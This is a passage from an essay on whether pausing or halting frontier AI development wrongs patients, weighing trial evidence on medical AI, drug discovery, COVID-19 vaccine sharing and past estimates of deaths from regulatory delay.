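A pause that companies agree on among themselves is harder to classify. If every leading laboratory voluntarily stops for six months, each is only withholding its own work, even though patients can't get the benefits elsewhere. But if the laboratories also persuade chip suppliers not to sell to a newcomer who wants to continue, they are blocking someone else's work and are clearly responsible to the patients it would have helped.

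### A ban, a pause and a research budget

The argument against a ban is therefore barely weaker if no one in particular has a duty to provide AI's benefits. Defenders of a ban have to argue that it is justified or that the people complaining had too slight a connection with the benefit, because they can't claim that there is no one to direct the complaint to. Opponents lose only the further claim that the government owed people the cure itself, unless they can point to something, such as the Covenant, that gave the government that duty.

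This problem nearly defeats the argument when a company pauses voluntarily. Critics can still call the pause foolish, say that the company has exaggerated the danger, or ask it to publish its reasons. But to claim that it has violated the rights of the sick, they need to show that it broke a promise, made people dependent on it, or was the only one able to rescue them. Most pauses in training or releasing a general model involve none of these. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is "a form of murder" is therefore weakest against voluntary pauses.

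A demand for public investment is stronger than one might expect of a positive duty, at least in countries that have joined the Covenant, because the Committee makes states responsible for meeting it. One of their core obligations is to give priority in public spending to research where the need is greatest in health, food and other basics. The Committee also calls for a national plan with adequate funding, and for benchmarks and time frames against which people can measure progress (paragraphs 87 and 88). It adds that a state can violate the right by omission and that victims need a remedy for that too (paragraph 89). It doesn't specify how much states should spend, so a British patient can demand that her government have a plan and explain why it neglects her disease, but not that it spend a particular sum on AI drug discovery.

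That demand does not count against slowing AI, since a government can halt the largest training runs and still pay for medical AI. It might also decide, after looking at where the need is greatest, to fund clinics and field trials before computing power.

An American patient can't use the Covenant to demand such a plan. On Feinberg's account, her need is a good reason for Congress to take on the duty, but not yet grounds for saying Congress has broken one.

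## What medical and economic benefits has AI produced, and what holds back the rest?

By late 2026, AI had helped radiologists find more breast cancers, clinicians in Nairobi make fewer mistakes, and chemists in China bring a new drug to market. There is much less evidence that it has helped patients live longer. AI saves a life only if it changes what doctors do, the change works, and the patient would otherwise have died. Few trials have followed patients long enough to find out whether this happens. The economic evidence shows a similar gap between how much people use AI and how much they have gained from it.

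### Finding disease earlier

The best evidence on detection comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports the trial's earlier results, in which radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do.

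The trial's final results came out in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Chance could easily explain the difference, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented it as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show only that the software was not more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard.

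The clearest gain was in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. It was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. According to ecancer, screening caught 338 of 420 cancers with the software and 262 of 355 without it. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra 76 would probably not otherwise have been found within two years.

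Some of those tumours would have become dangerous later, and screening exists to find them early. Others might never have harmed the woman, so she would have been treated for nothing. Doctors call finding such tumours overdiagnosis. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel leans towards the view that finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that the researchers measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on both is unknown.

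The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, added in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial did not assess long-term outcomes or whether the software is worth its cost.

Colonoscopy trials have the same limitation. In one trial of 685 patients, software that highlights growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the researchers did not follow the patients to see who got cancer.

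A trial in Taiwan, reported by Lin and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, did measure deaths among nearly 16,000 hospital patients. Doctors for some of the patients got an alert when software analysing an electrocardiogram flagged a high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% of the others. AI can therefore save lives, at least among hospital patients whose doctors can act on the danger at once. But for a woman with a pea-sized tumour, it may take ten years or more to learn whether finding it helped her.

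### Better decisions in the clinic

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, added an AI assistant to its electronic records to check clinicians' work. The assistant, a language model, reviews each visit as the clinician types and shows a red, yellow or green signal. The clinician must look at a red warning before continuing but may then ignore it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

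In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the assistant uses, so an independent test was desirable.

In a later randomised trial in the same chain, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 clinicians the assistant and left 51 without it, then followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result instead leaned in favour of the assistant, but it was still compatible with no effect. They estimated that the assistant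 would lead to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

Yet the same trial confirmed that clinicians worked better with the assistant. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used it. Both results can be true because about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so an error often did no visible harm within two weeks. Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure properly, would take years to appear. Agweyu and colleagues also note that Penda's standards were already high, which left less to improve. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

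### New drugs

Rentosertib is the best-known test of whether AI can find a drug that works. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and that no existing drug can reverse. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients that was mainly meant to check safety. For 12 weeks, 54 patients took one of three doses and 17 took a placebo.

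Side effects of some kind were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20. But only 18 patients took that dose. The advantage over placebo was about 119 millilitres, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 250, based on a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, seven of these 18 patients had a serious adverse event, against three of the 17 on placebo, though Xu and colleagues describe the rate of serious events caused by treatment as low. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug extends life.

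AI's contribution is clearer in the speed of drug discovery. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a protein to naming a molecule worth developing, as it reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. However, AJMC notes that drugs discovered with AI have so far failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, so companies may be reaching trials sooner without yet having better drugs.

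Whether regulators have approved an AI-discovered drug depends on the country and on what counts as AI-discovered. In September 2026, Chinese media reported that the national regulator had conditionally approved a COVID-19 pill from Westlake University for adults with mild or moderate infections. Liu (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, calls it the first original drug that China has approved after AI-assisted development. The team screened 49 billion compounds down to just over 100. An AI model then picked nine to make and test, and six of them worked well against the virus's key enzyme. It took three and a half years to get from discovery to the end of the trials. "AI-assisted" is a fair description, because most of the work was ordinary chemistry and testing.

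No AI-discovered drug had full US approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, which can make life miserable but rarely kills. The drug did well in large trials, and the tracker expects an approval decision in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

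### Earnings and software

Business use of AI has grown much faster than its economic results. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

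AI may have produced benefits even where earnings are flat. If every bank uses AI to process mortgages more cheaply, competition may pass the savings on to borrowers without raising any bank's profits. A student who learns algebra from a free chatbot doesn't add to anyone's earnings either. But a survey of managers can't show that such gains are large, and the 37% includes everyone who reported any effect, however small.

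Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software, where AI has probably changed daily work the most. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The extra code may include useful repairs that never appear as a release, but without a matching rise in downloads, it is hard to argue that the benefit to users has grown as much as coding activity.

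A counter-argument is that the benefits of big inventions usually come late. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the whole factory around small motors, which took decades. Something similar may be true of AI, in which case the figures for 2026 understate its eventual benefits. Much of the delay would then come from how companies organise their work, which a newer model would not fix by itself.

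### A century of biology in ten years

The largest claims for AI in medicine are about systems more capable than any in these trials. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He was counting from the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, so a disappointing trial of a 2024 chatbot does not refute his prediction.

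Amodei gave three main reasons. First, he had in mind a virtual biologist that would design experiments, direct people or robots to run them, and invent new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. Second, he thought a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests that talent limits progress, and AI could supply much more of it. He guessed that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Third, he argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, got through trials much faster.

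The third reason has a sound statistical basis. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so researchers can confirm a drug that works twice as well with about a quarter of the patients. If AI produced much stronger drugs, trials could be smaller and quicker. But stronger drugs would help far less with safety testing. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers still need about 3,000 patients, however well the drug is designed. They also cannot learn the effects of taking a pill for ten years from a six-month trial.

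In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, criticised the emphasis on research. They argued that a scientist's job involves much more than reasoning, so AI that could do all of it could also do most other jobs. They expected this wider automation to bring most of the economic gain. Their objection is to where Amodei expects the benefits to come from more than to how large they could be.

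People who have used AI to make drugs are also more cautious about what it has achieved so far. Huang Jing, a professor who worked on the Chinese COVID-19 pill, told Liu that AI had made drug research cheaper and more efficient but had not yet transformed the whole system, because teams mostly use it for a single early step.

Amodei now wants a slower pace but remains as hopeful about cures as before. His forecast deserves to be taken seriously because he knows the technology well, but he also sells it, and a forecast is not evidence in the way that the results of the MASAI trial are.

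### Trials, factories and clinics

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today should want superintelligence fairly soon because it might cure disease and even ageing. But he thinks AI systems just short of general human ability are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass through long trials and then take more time to reach enough people to make a difference worldwide. He thinks the great medical gains would come after superintelligence arrives.

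Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI suggest that about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25% to 30% through phase 3. Together, these rates mean that only six or seven in every 100 drugs that enter trials complete all three phases. The phases can take about two to seven years in total, and the regulator's review follows. *AI Meets IPF*, written by people who helped develop rentosertib, accepts that faster discovery is of no use if the drugs then fail their trials.

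Suppose a drug takes 12 years, four to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls by only 30%, to 8.4 years. AI could do much more by raising the share of drugs that pass trials, since twice as many successes from the same number of trials would mean twice as many new medicines.

Patients can still have trouble getting a drug after it is approved. Semaglutide, which treats diabetes and obesity, was already on sale when demand exceeded what factories could produce, and the FDA listed it as in shortage from 2022 until early 2025. A simple pill is easier to make in bulk than an injection or a treatment that technicians prepare from each patient's own cells. Many patients will also wait because they are poor, which is a separate problem from the pace of science.

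Doctors also have to use the tools they are given. The first version of Penda's assistant ran only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. In the randomised trial, clinicians fully followed the advice behind a red warning about a fifth of the time and ignored it in nearly a quarter of cases. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors working through written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of the potential benefit was lost in how doctors used it. Korom and colleagues conclude that the worst bottleneck in medical AI is now putting models to use, not making better ones.

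Adoption can also be quick, as in breast screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the software. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says this is fairly easy because it mainly means adding a program to existing computer systems. Sweden already had the scanners and radiologists, and already invited women aged 40 to 74 to be screened. A country without a screening programme would have to set all of that up first.

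Slowing AI can delay treatment even if trials and clinics account for most of the wait, because testing can't start until a drug has been found. If a future model would find Ana's drug in 2028 and testing would take six years, she would get it in 2034. If a halt delayed the model by a year, she would get the drug in 2035.

A halt to AI development does less harm when earlier advances are still waiting to be used. If trial centres can test ten drugs a year and chemists already have thirty waiting, the centres will stay busy for three years whether or not a new model produces another. Patients would then lose only if the new model's drugs were good enough to be tested ahead of those already waiting, as Amodei expects them to be. Similarly, Penda's clinicians could gain a good deal from the model they already have by following its advice more often when it is right.

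### What a halt on frontier training would stop

Transpara, the software used in MASAI, doesn't depend on frontier models. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a type of program suited to recognising patterns in images. A ban on training the largest general-purpose models would not affect it, and its makers could go on improving it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% for the version in the Swedish trial. The newer version was no better at flagging interval cancers.

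Rentosertib also came from specialised software. The Chinese pill apparently did too, since its team describes a model built for one viral enzyme. The Nairobi assistant, by contrast, runs on GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that was at or near the frontier in 2024. The assistant would keep working if new training were halted. Penda preferred GPT-4o even to slower "reasoning" models, because advice that arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient is of little use.

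| Benefit | Best result so far | What it runs on | Effect of a halt on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | More cancers found; deaths not measured | Specialised image software | None |
| Rentosertib | Early signs of better breathing in a small trial | Specialised drug-discovery software | Little or none |
| Chinese COVID-19 pill | Conditional approval | Specialised model for one enzyme | None |
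| Nairobi clinic assistant | Fewer errors; no clear effect on patients | Existing general model | Keeps working; no better successor |
| Coding tools | Far more code, somewhat more software | General models | Keep working; no better successors |
| A century of biology in ten years | A forecast | General models that nobody has built yet | Delayed for as long as the halt lasts |

A halt would thus leave most of the best-supported benefits unaffected, and the benefit it would delay most is still a forecast. This depends on how legislators write the halt, since even a narrow limit on computing power could apply to a very large model built only for biology.

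Opponents of a halt can argue that this division is already out of date. Specialised software reads scans or designs molecules, but a general model can read the literature, propose an experiment, write the code to analyse the results and suggest what to try next. Researchers who build specialised tools use general models to write much of their code, so better general models speed up the specialised work too. Training large models also tends to lead to small, fast ones, because developers use the large models to train them. A clinic that wants quick, cheap advice in 2029 may therefore need somebody to train a very large model in 2027. These are good points, and they make the table's "little or none" less certain.

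The opponents' most prominent example is disputed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its general model, Claude, had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. Enzymes are proteins that carry out chemical reactions in living things, and biologists have turned some into important tools. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

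The argument about slowing AI depends less on who deserves credit for the discovery than on what would have happened without the model. If Claude found something important that the Copenhagen group had missed, it brought the discovery forward, but if the group already understood the system, the world would have had the discovery anyway, perhaps at about the same time. No one has been treated with the result in either case, and it would still have to go through the same trials and manufacturing as any other. Biologists could also keep using the model during a halt on training new ones, because it already exists.

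Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could come from AI short of general human ability, or from specialised uses of more advanced systems that are not widely released. If he is right, a government could slow the general release of the most powerful models and still let a few laboratories use them for medicine under supervision. Patients would lose less from the restriction than the table implies. This would work for a delay in release but not for a halt in training, because the laboratories would need a model to use.

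## Does the right call for faster progress or fairer sharing?

The right calls for both, but its instructions to states are far more detailed on sharing. General Comment 25 has a few sentences on advancing science and several pages on who should get the results. The difference in length doesn't mean that sharing comes first, and people who want AI to move quickly argue that speed is what the poorest need most.

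### The duty to advance science

The case for speed begins with the Committee's statement that scientific progress must actually be happening. In paragraph 46 of the United Nations comment, the Committee adds that states must "actively promote the advancement of science" as well as let people do it. In paragraph 67, it applies this duty to medicine, saying that states should support research that creates new treatments. An opponent of slowing AI can argue that a government with a duty to promote medical research is hardly free to obstruct the most promising tool for it.

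This is a reasonable argument, but a government that halted the largest training runs could still provide most of what the Committee lists in paragraph 46, such as research budgets and academic freedom. The Committee also says in paragraph 6 that states should put uses of science that serve peace and human rights ahead of other uses, so a malaria vaccine has a better claim to public support than software that places advertisements.

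The Committee does ask for faster discovery in its paragraph on pandemics, where it recommends that countries share their best scientific knowledge with one another to "expedite the discovery of effective treatments and vaccines".

### The duty to share

Under paragraph 37, states should give priority to innovations that serve the needs of people living in poverty and make sure those people can get them. The Committee reasons that richer households can buy the newest and most expensive technology, which makes them more productive and widens the inequality that let them buy it. AI could easily have this effect. If an accountant in Zurich has an AI system that does half her routine work and her competitor in Lusaka can't afford one, the Zurich accountant will probably keep winning clients.

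The Committee applies the same concern to developing countries, which it says should have affordable access to research results and their applications (paragraph 79). In paragraph 80, it asks states to share benefits with those countries "with due incentives and regulations", so it doesn't expect inventors to work for nothing.

Much of the rest concerns intellectual property. The Committee accepts that patents encourage invention, but it identifies three problems with them. Private money goes to profitable research, which leaves some diseases of the poor neglected. Some rules keep scientific information secret for years. And a patent holder can set a price that poor patients or poor countries can't pay. Yu illustrates the first problem with the first malaria vaccine for children, which took thirty years to develop and might have taken less time with more funding.

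States therefore have a duty under paragraph 62 to prevent unreasonable prices for essential medicines from undermining the right to health. In paragraph 69, the Committee recommends compulsory licences and tells states not to grant disproportionately long patents on new medicines.

The Committee gives some guidance on what a government should do first if it can't do everything at once. States may realise the right as a whole gradually, but under paragraph 25 they must act immediately against discrimination in who enjoys it, including on grounds of poverty. The core obligations on critical treatments and on research where the need is greatest also come first. The core obligations include a strategy for developing science too, but the Committee says nothing there about its pace.

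Yu reads the Committee as largely neutral between advancing science and spreading it, because paragraph 14 requires both. On his reading, a defender of strong patents can use the right to argue that science must advance before anyone can decide who should benefit. Yu is right about paragraph 14, but the core obligations lean towards access, particularly for treatments that already exist.

A duty to share the benefits of science would be odd without a duty to advance science. If equality were all that mattered, a government could satisfy the right by making sure nobody had AI diagnosis. The Committee rules that out by requiring states to help people benefit from new technologies.

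### Receiving science and taking part in it

Calls for faster progress and calls for fairer sharing both treat most people as recipients of science. Besson thinks this is a mistake that the Covenant introduced. The English text of the Universal Declaration uses "share in", while the French, Spanish and Russian versions use a word that means "participate". The Covenant's clause mentions only enjoying the benefits. In Besson's view, the new wording separated scientists from everyone else, who was left to wait for the products. It also meant that the right added little, because people who wanted a medicine could rely on the right to health instead, and in practice they did.

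In *Do we really have a right to science*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly worries that the word "share" can suggest an elite that does the research and then graciously hands out products. He also asks whether everyone can have a right to a hugely expensive new drug.

The Committee has since corrected much of the problem. It now describes the right as one "to participate in and to enjoy" the benefits of science, and it wants ordinary people to be able to do research and help decide its direction.

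Participation in research affects which drugs exist, even if a patient with pneumonia wants an antibiotic more than a seat on a research council. If the families who lose children to malaria had controlled more of the world's research money, the vaccine would probably not have taken thirty years. The Committee makes a related point in paragraph 48, where it objects to advising poor states to do only applied science, on the grounds that this widens the gap in knowledge and power between countries.

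Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. People in other countries can use the models if they can afford them, but they have little influence over what the models are built to do. Faster development by the same few companies wouldn't give them more influence, and neither would much lower prices.

### COVID-19 vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, vaccines were developed quickly but distributed unequally. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and that December a British nurse gave the first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial, though vaccines usually take many years to develop. Rich countries had ordered early and in bulk. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of their people had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

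India and South Africa had seen this coming. In October 2020 they asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend more than thirty provisions of its intellectual property agreement for products needed against COVID-19. More than sixty members backed the proposal. Yu sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters said that a waiver would let other manufacturers make vaccines without fear of lawsuits or of customs officers seizing their shipments. They thought compulsory licences were inadequate because factories also needed the original makers' know-how. (A waiver wouldn't by itself have made a company teach its methods to a rival either.)

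Opponents replied that shortages of raw materials, suitable factories and people who knew how to run them were a bigger obstacle than patents. They also warned that companies would invest less in preparing for the next pandemic if governments took away their reward for responding to this one. The research behind the mRNA vaccines had begun more than a decade before COVID-19 appeared.

In April 2021, the Committee strongly recommended that states support the waiver proposed by India and South Africa. But the proposal didn't mention human rights, and Yu doubts that human rights could have decided the dispute. The right to health supports giving existing vaccines to as many people as possible, but it also supports research on vaccines against new variants. These aims competed for limited money and factory space.

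Yu suggests that the case for sharing is stronger when so many people are dying or seriously ill that countries need the product to meet the minimum core of the rights to life and health. Yu also suggests that the case for patents is weaker when another way of paying for invention works as well. In 2021 both considerations seem to have favoured sharing. Millions of people were dying, and governments had paid for much of the research and taken on much of the financial risk, as the United States did through Operation Warp Speed. But it is still disputed how well public money can replace patents in ordinary times.

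WTO members agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, when COVID-19 vaccine doses were already plentiful. For five years, it let eligible developing countries authorise production of the vaccines without the patent owner's consent.

Two groups of researchers have estimated the harm done by the unequal distribution. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley, Toor and colleagues (2022) used deaths in 185 countries to fit a model of how the virus spreads. When they ran the model without vaccines, it produced 19.8 million more deaths in one year. They also estimated that about 600,000 more deaths would have been prevented if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. But this estimate added doses where they were missing without taking them from anyone else.

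In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, Moore, Hill, Dyson and colleagues (2022) used data from 152 countries to estimate how many deaths would have been prevented if countries had shared the doses more equally. They estimated 1.3 million by the end of 2021, or 3.8 million if rich countries, having fewer doses, had also kept measures such as social distancing for longer.

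These figures are rough because nobody knows how people would have behaved. Without vaccines, governments would presumably have kept more restrictions in place, so 19.8 million is probably too high. Still, having vaccines in 2021 seems to have saved roughly five to fifteen times as many lives as sharing them fairly would have added. The benefit didn't all go to the rich, since Watson and colleagues attribute about 7.4 million of the prevented deaths to the lower-income countries that were eligible for donor-funded doses. People in those countries were much better off getting vaccines in 2021, even unfairly distributed, than they would have been waiting until 2022 for a fair share.

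This is good evidence that speed can matter more than sharing. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, because the vaccine developers knew which virus they were fighting and had candidates in trials within months. The comparison between speed and sharing also does not support hoarding. Once the doses existed, unequal distribution led to deaths without making progress any faster, unless sharing would have discouraged later research, as the waiver's opponents feared.

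### Do the worst off gain most from speed?

Bostrom, who favours developing superintelligence fairly soon, argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want it sooner than the young and comfortable. A woman of eighty may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy student almost certainly will. Someone whose life is hard also has less to lose if AI goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well.

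He then adds prioritarianism, the moral principle that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. A government that accepted this would give extra weight to the people who can't wait, so the best date for superintelligence would be earlier than if the government counted everyone's interests equally.

Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this does not give their people more time to wait, because the age difference is too small to cancel the gap in life expectancy. At birth, that gap can exceed 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. It is much smaller when measured by the years that people now alive have left, but the poor still have fewer on average.

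The argument also depends on what makes the length of a life fortunate or unfortunate. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the old get priority and the best date moves earlier. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. The young would then have the most to lose from a disaster, because they haven't yet had their seventy years, and the best date would be significantly later. He rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. If medicine could restore an eighty-year-old's health, it is hard to see why her next decade should count for little. That seems right, though it assumes she would have access to the medicine.

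Bostrom says little about whether AI's benefits would be shared fairly. He notes that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he puts this "outside the scope" of his paper. The omission matters for the poor. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill a farmer in Malawi and a banker in New York alike, but a cure might reach the farmer decades later than the banker, or never. The less likely she is to get the cure in time, the less she loses by waiting for safer AI.

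Medical treatments can take decades to reach everyone who needs them. In March 2025, the United Nations' child mortality group estimated that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, including 2.3 million newborns. Most died of causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat, such as pneumonia, malaria, diarrhoea and the complications of premature birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa was about 18 times as likely to die before turning five as one born in Australia or New Zealand. Diarrhoea alone kills more than 400,000 young children a year, according to the World Health Organization. The standard treatment, a cheap solution of sugar and salts, has been in use for about half a century, but fewer than half of the children who need it get it.

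The children in these cases need clean water, clinics, trained staff and someone to pay for them, none of which requires a new discovery. When Bostrom claims that the poor have less to lose, he treats their present hardship as fixed, although rich countries could relieve much of it with things they could buy today. He could fairly answer that rich countries have had decades to do this and haven't.

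Access to AI is unequal too. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, against 23% in low-income countries. Microsoft, which sells AI, estimated from data on the use of its products that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer Global North were using generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. That gap had grown by nearly a percentage point in six months.

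AI might still reach the poor more easily than hospitals do. A clinic can get software over a phone connection, and the assistant in Nairobi shows that a general model can help clinicians in a country with few doctors. If superintelligence made everything cheap to produce, a person might need only a small fraction of its benefits to be far better off. But prices can stay high even when production costs are low.

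Suppose AI leads to a treatment in 2035, and it takes 15 years to reach poor countries, as new vaccines sometimes have. A patient there would get it in 2050, or in 2052 if AI development halted for two years. If governments accepted the halt but cut the distribution time to ten years, she would get it in 2047, three years sooner than with no halt and 15-year distribution. With ten-year distribution and no halt, she would get it in 2045, so the halt would still delay her treatment by two years. But someone mainly concerned about the poor should be at least as interested in shortening the 15-year distribution time as in avoiding the two-year halt.

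### When speed and sharing compete

Faster progress and fairer sharing often don't compete. Countries can't share a medicine that nobody has invented, and inventors have more reason to work on a disease if they know patients will be able to get the drug. Research on malaria or tuberculosis both speeds up progress and uses science more fairly. Knowledge is also easy to share, because a laboratory that sends its results to another still has them.

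Supporters of faster progress can add that new products tend to start expensive and become cheap. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. On this view, rich customers pay for the expensive early versions and everyone else gets cheaper ones a little later.

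HIV drugs became much cheaper over time, but largely because generic companies competed and because activists and governments fought over patents. Combinations that could keep patients alive became available in rich countries in 1996. In 2000 they still cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, though they cost less than that to make. Then Cipla, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, offered a combination for about $350 a year, and the price has since fallen below $50. These lower prices came too late for the people who had already died, and AIDS deaths worldwide kept rising until about 2004.

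Faster progress and fairer sharing compete when resources are scarce. In 2021, a Covid vaccine dose given to a healthy young adult in Canada couldn't go to a nurse in Uganda. A health ministry that spends $10 million on computing power for drug discovery can't spend it on treating children with diarrhoea. The Committee's duty to fund research where the need is greatest helps the ministry choose between research projects, but not decide how to divide money between research and treatment.

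Patents create a different conflict because they fund future inventions by keeping current ones expensive. Lowering drug prices today can therefore mean fewer new drugs later. The size of this effect depends on what other funding is available. In paragraph 62, the Committee recommends one alternative, the market entry reward, which pays a company for a successful drug separately from its sales. The company then has less reason to charge a high price, so patients can have cheaper drugs now without giving up better ones later.

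A halt on frontier training doesn't fit any of these conflicts neatly. It would free engineers, electricity and a great deal of money, but these wouldn't automatically go to clinics in Malawi. Investors might build offices instead. A government therefore can't defend a halt as a way of helping the poor unless it also does something for them, such as paying for clinics to use existing models. Critics of a halt who say it harms the world's poorest people likewise need to explain how and when the benefits of faster AI would have reached those people.

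The poorest countries would also have little say in the decision. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, or agreed not to, they would be choosing for about a billion people whose governments had no part in the negotiations. On Besson's view of the right, this would make either agreement defective, even if it turned out to be good for everyone.

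## How many lives would a delay cost?

Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI leads to deaths depends partly on how many deaths AI could prevent. If it could prevent every death in the world, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. If it could prevent one death in twenty, each year would lead to about 3 million. But a delay could also make human extinction less likely, and extinction would kill more than eight billion people. A small reduction in that risk can therefore outweigh the deaths from waiting.

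### Earlier counts of deaths from delay

Congress tightened US drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and drugs no longer went on sale automatically if the FDA missed a deadline. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what these amendments cost patients. He fitted a statistical model to the number of new drugs introduced each year before 1962 and used it to estimate that, without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 40 a year afterwards. They introduced only about 16. He used sales to estimate how much patients valued new drugs, then compared the loss with the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He concluded that the amendments hurt patients as much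 as a tax of roughly 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths per decade, while the agency's greater strictness compared with foreign regulators prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties.

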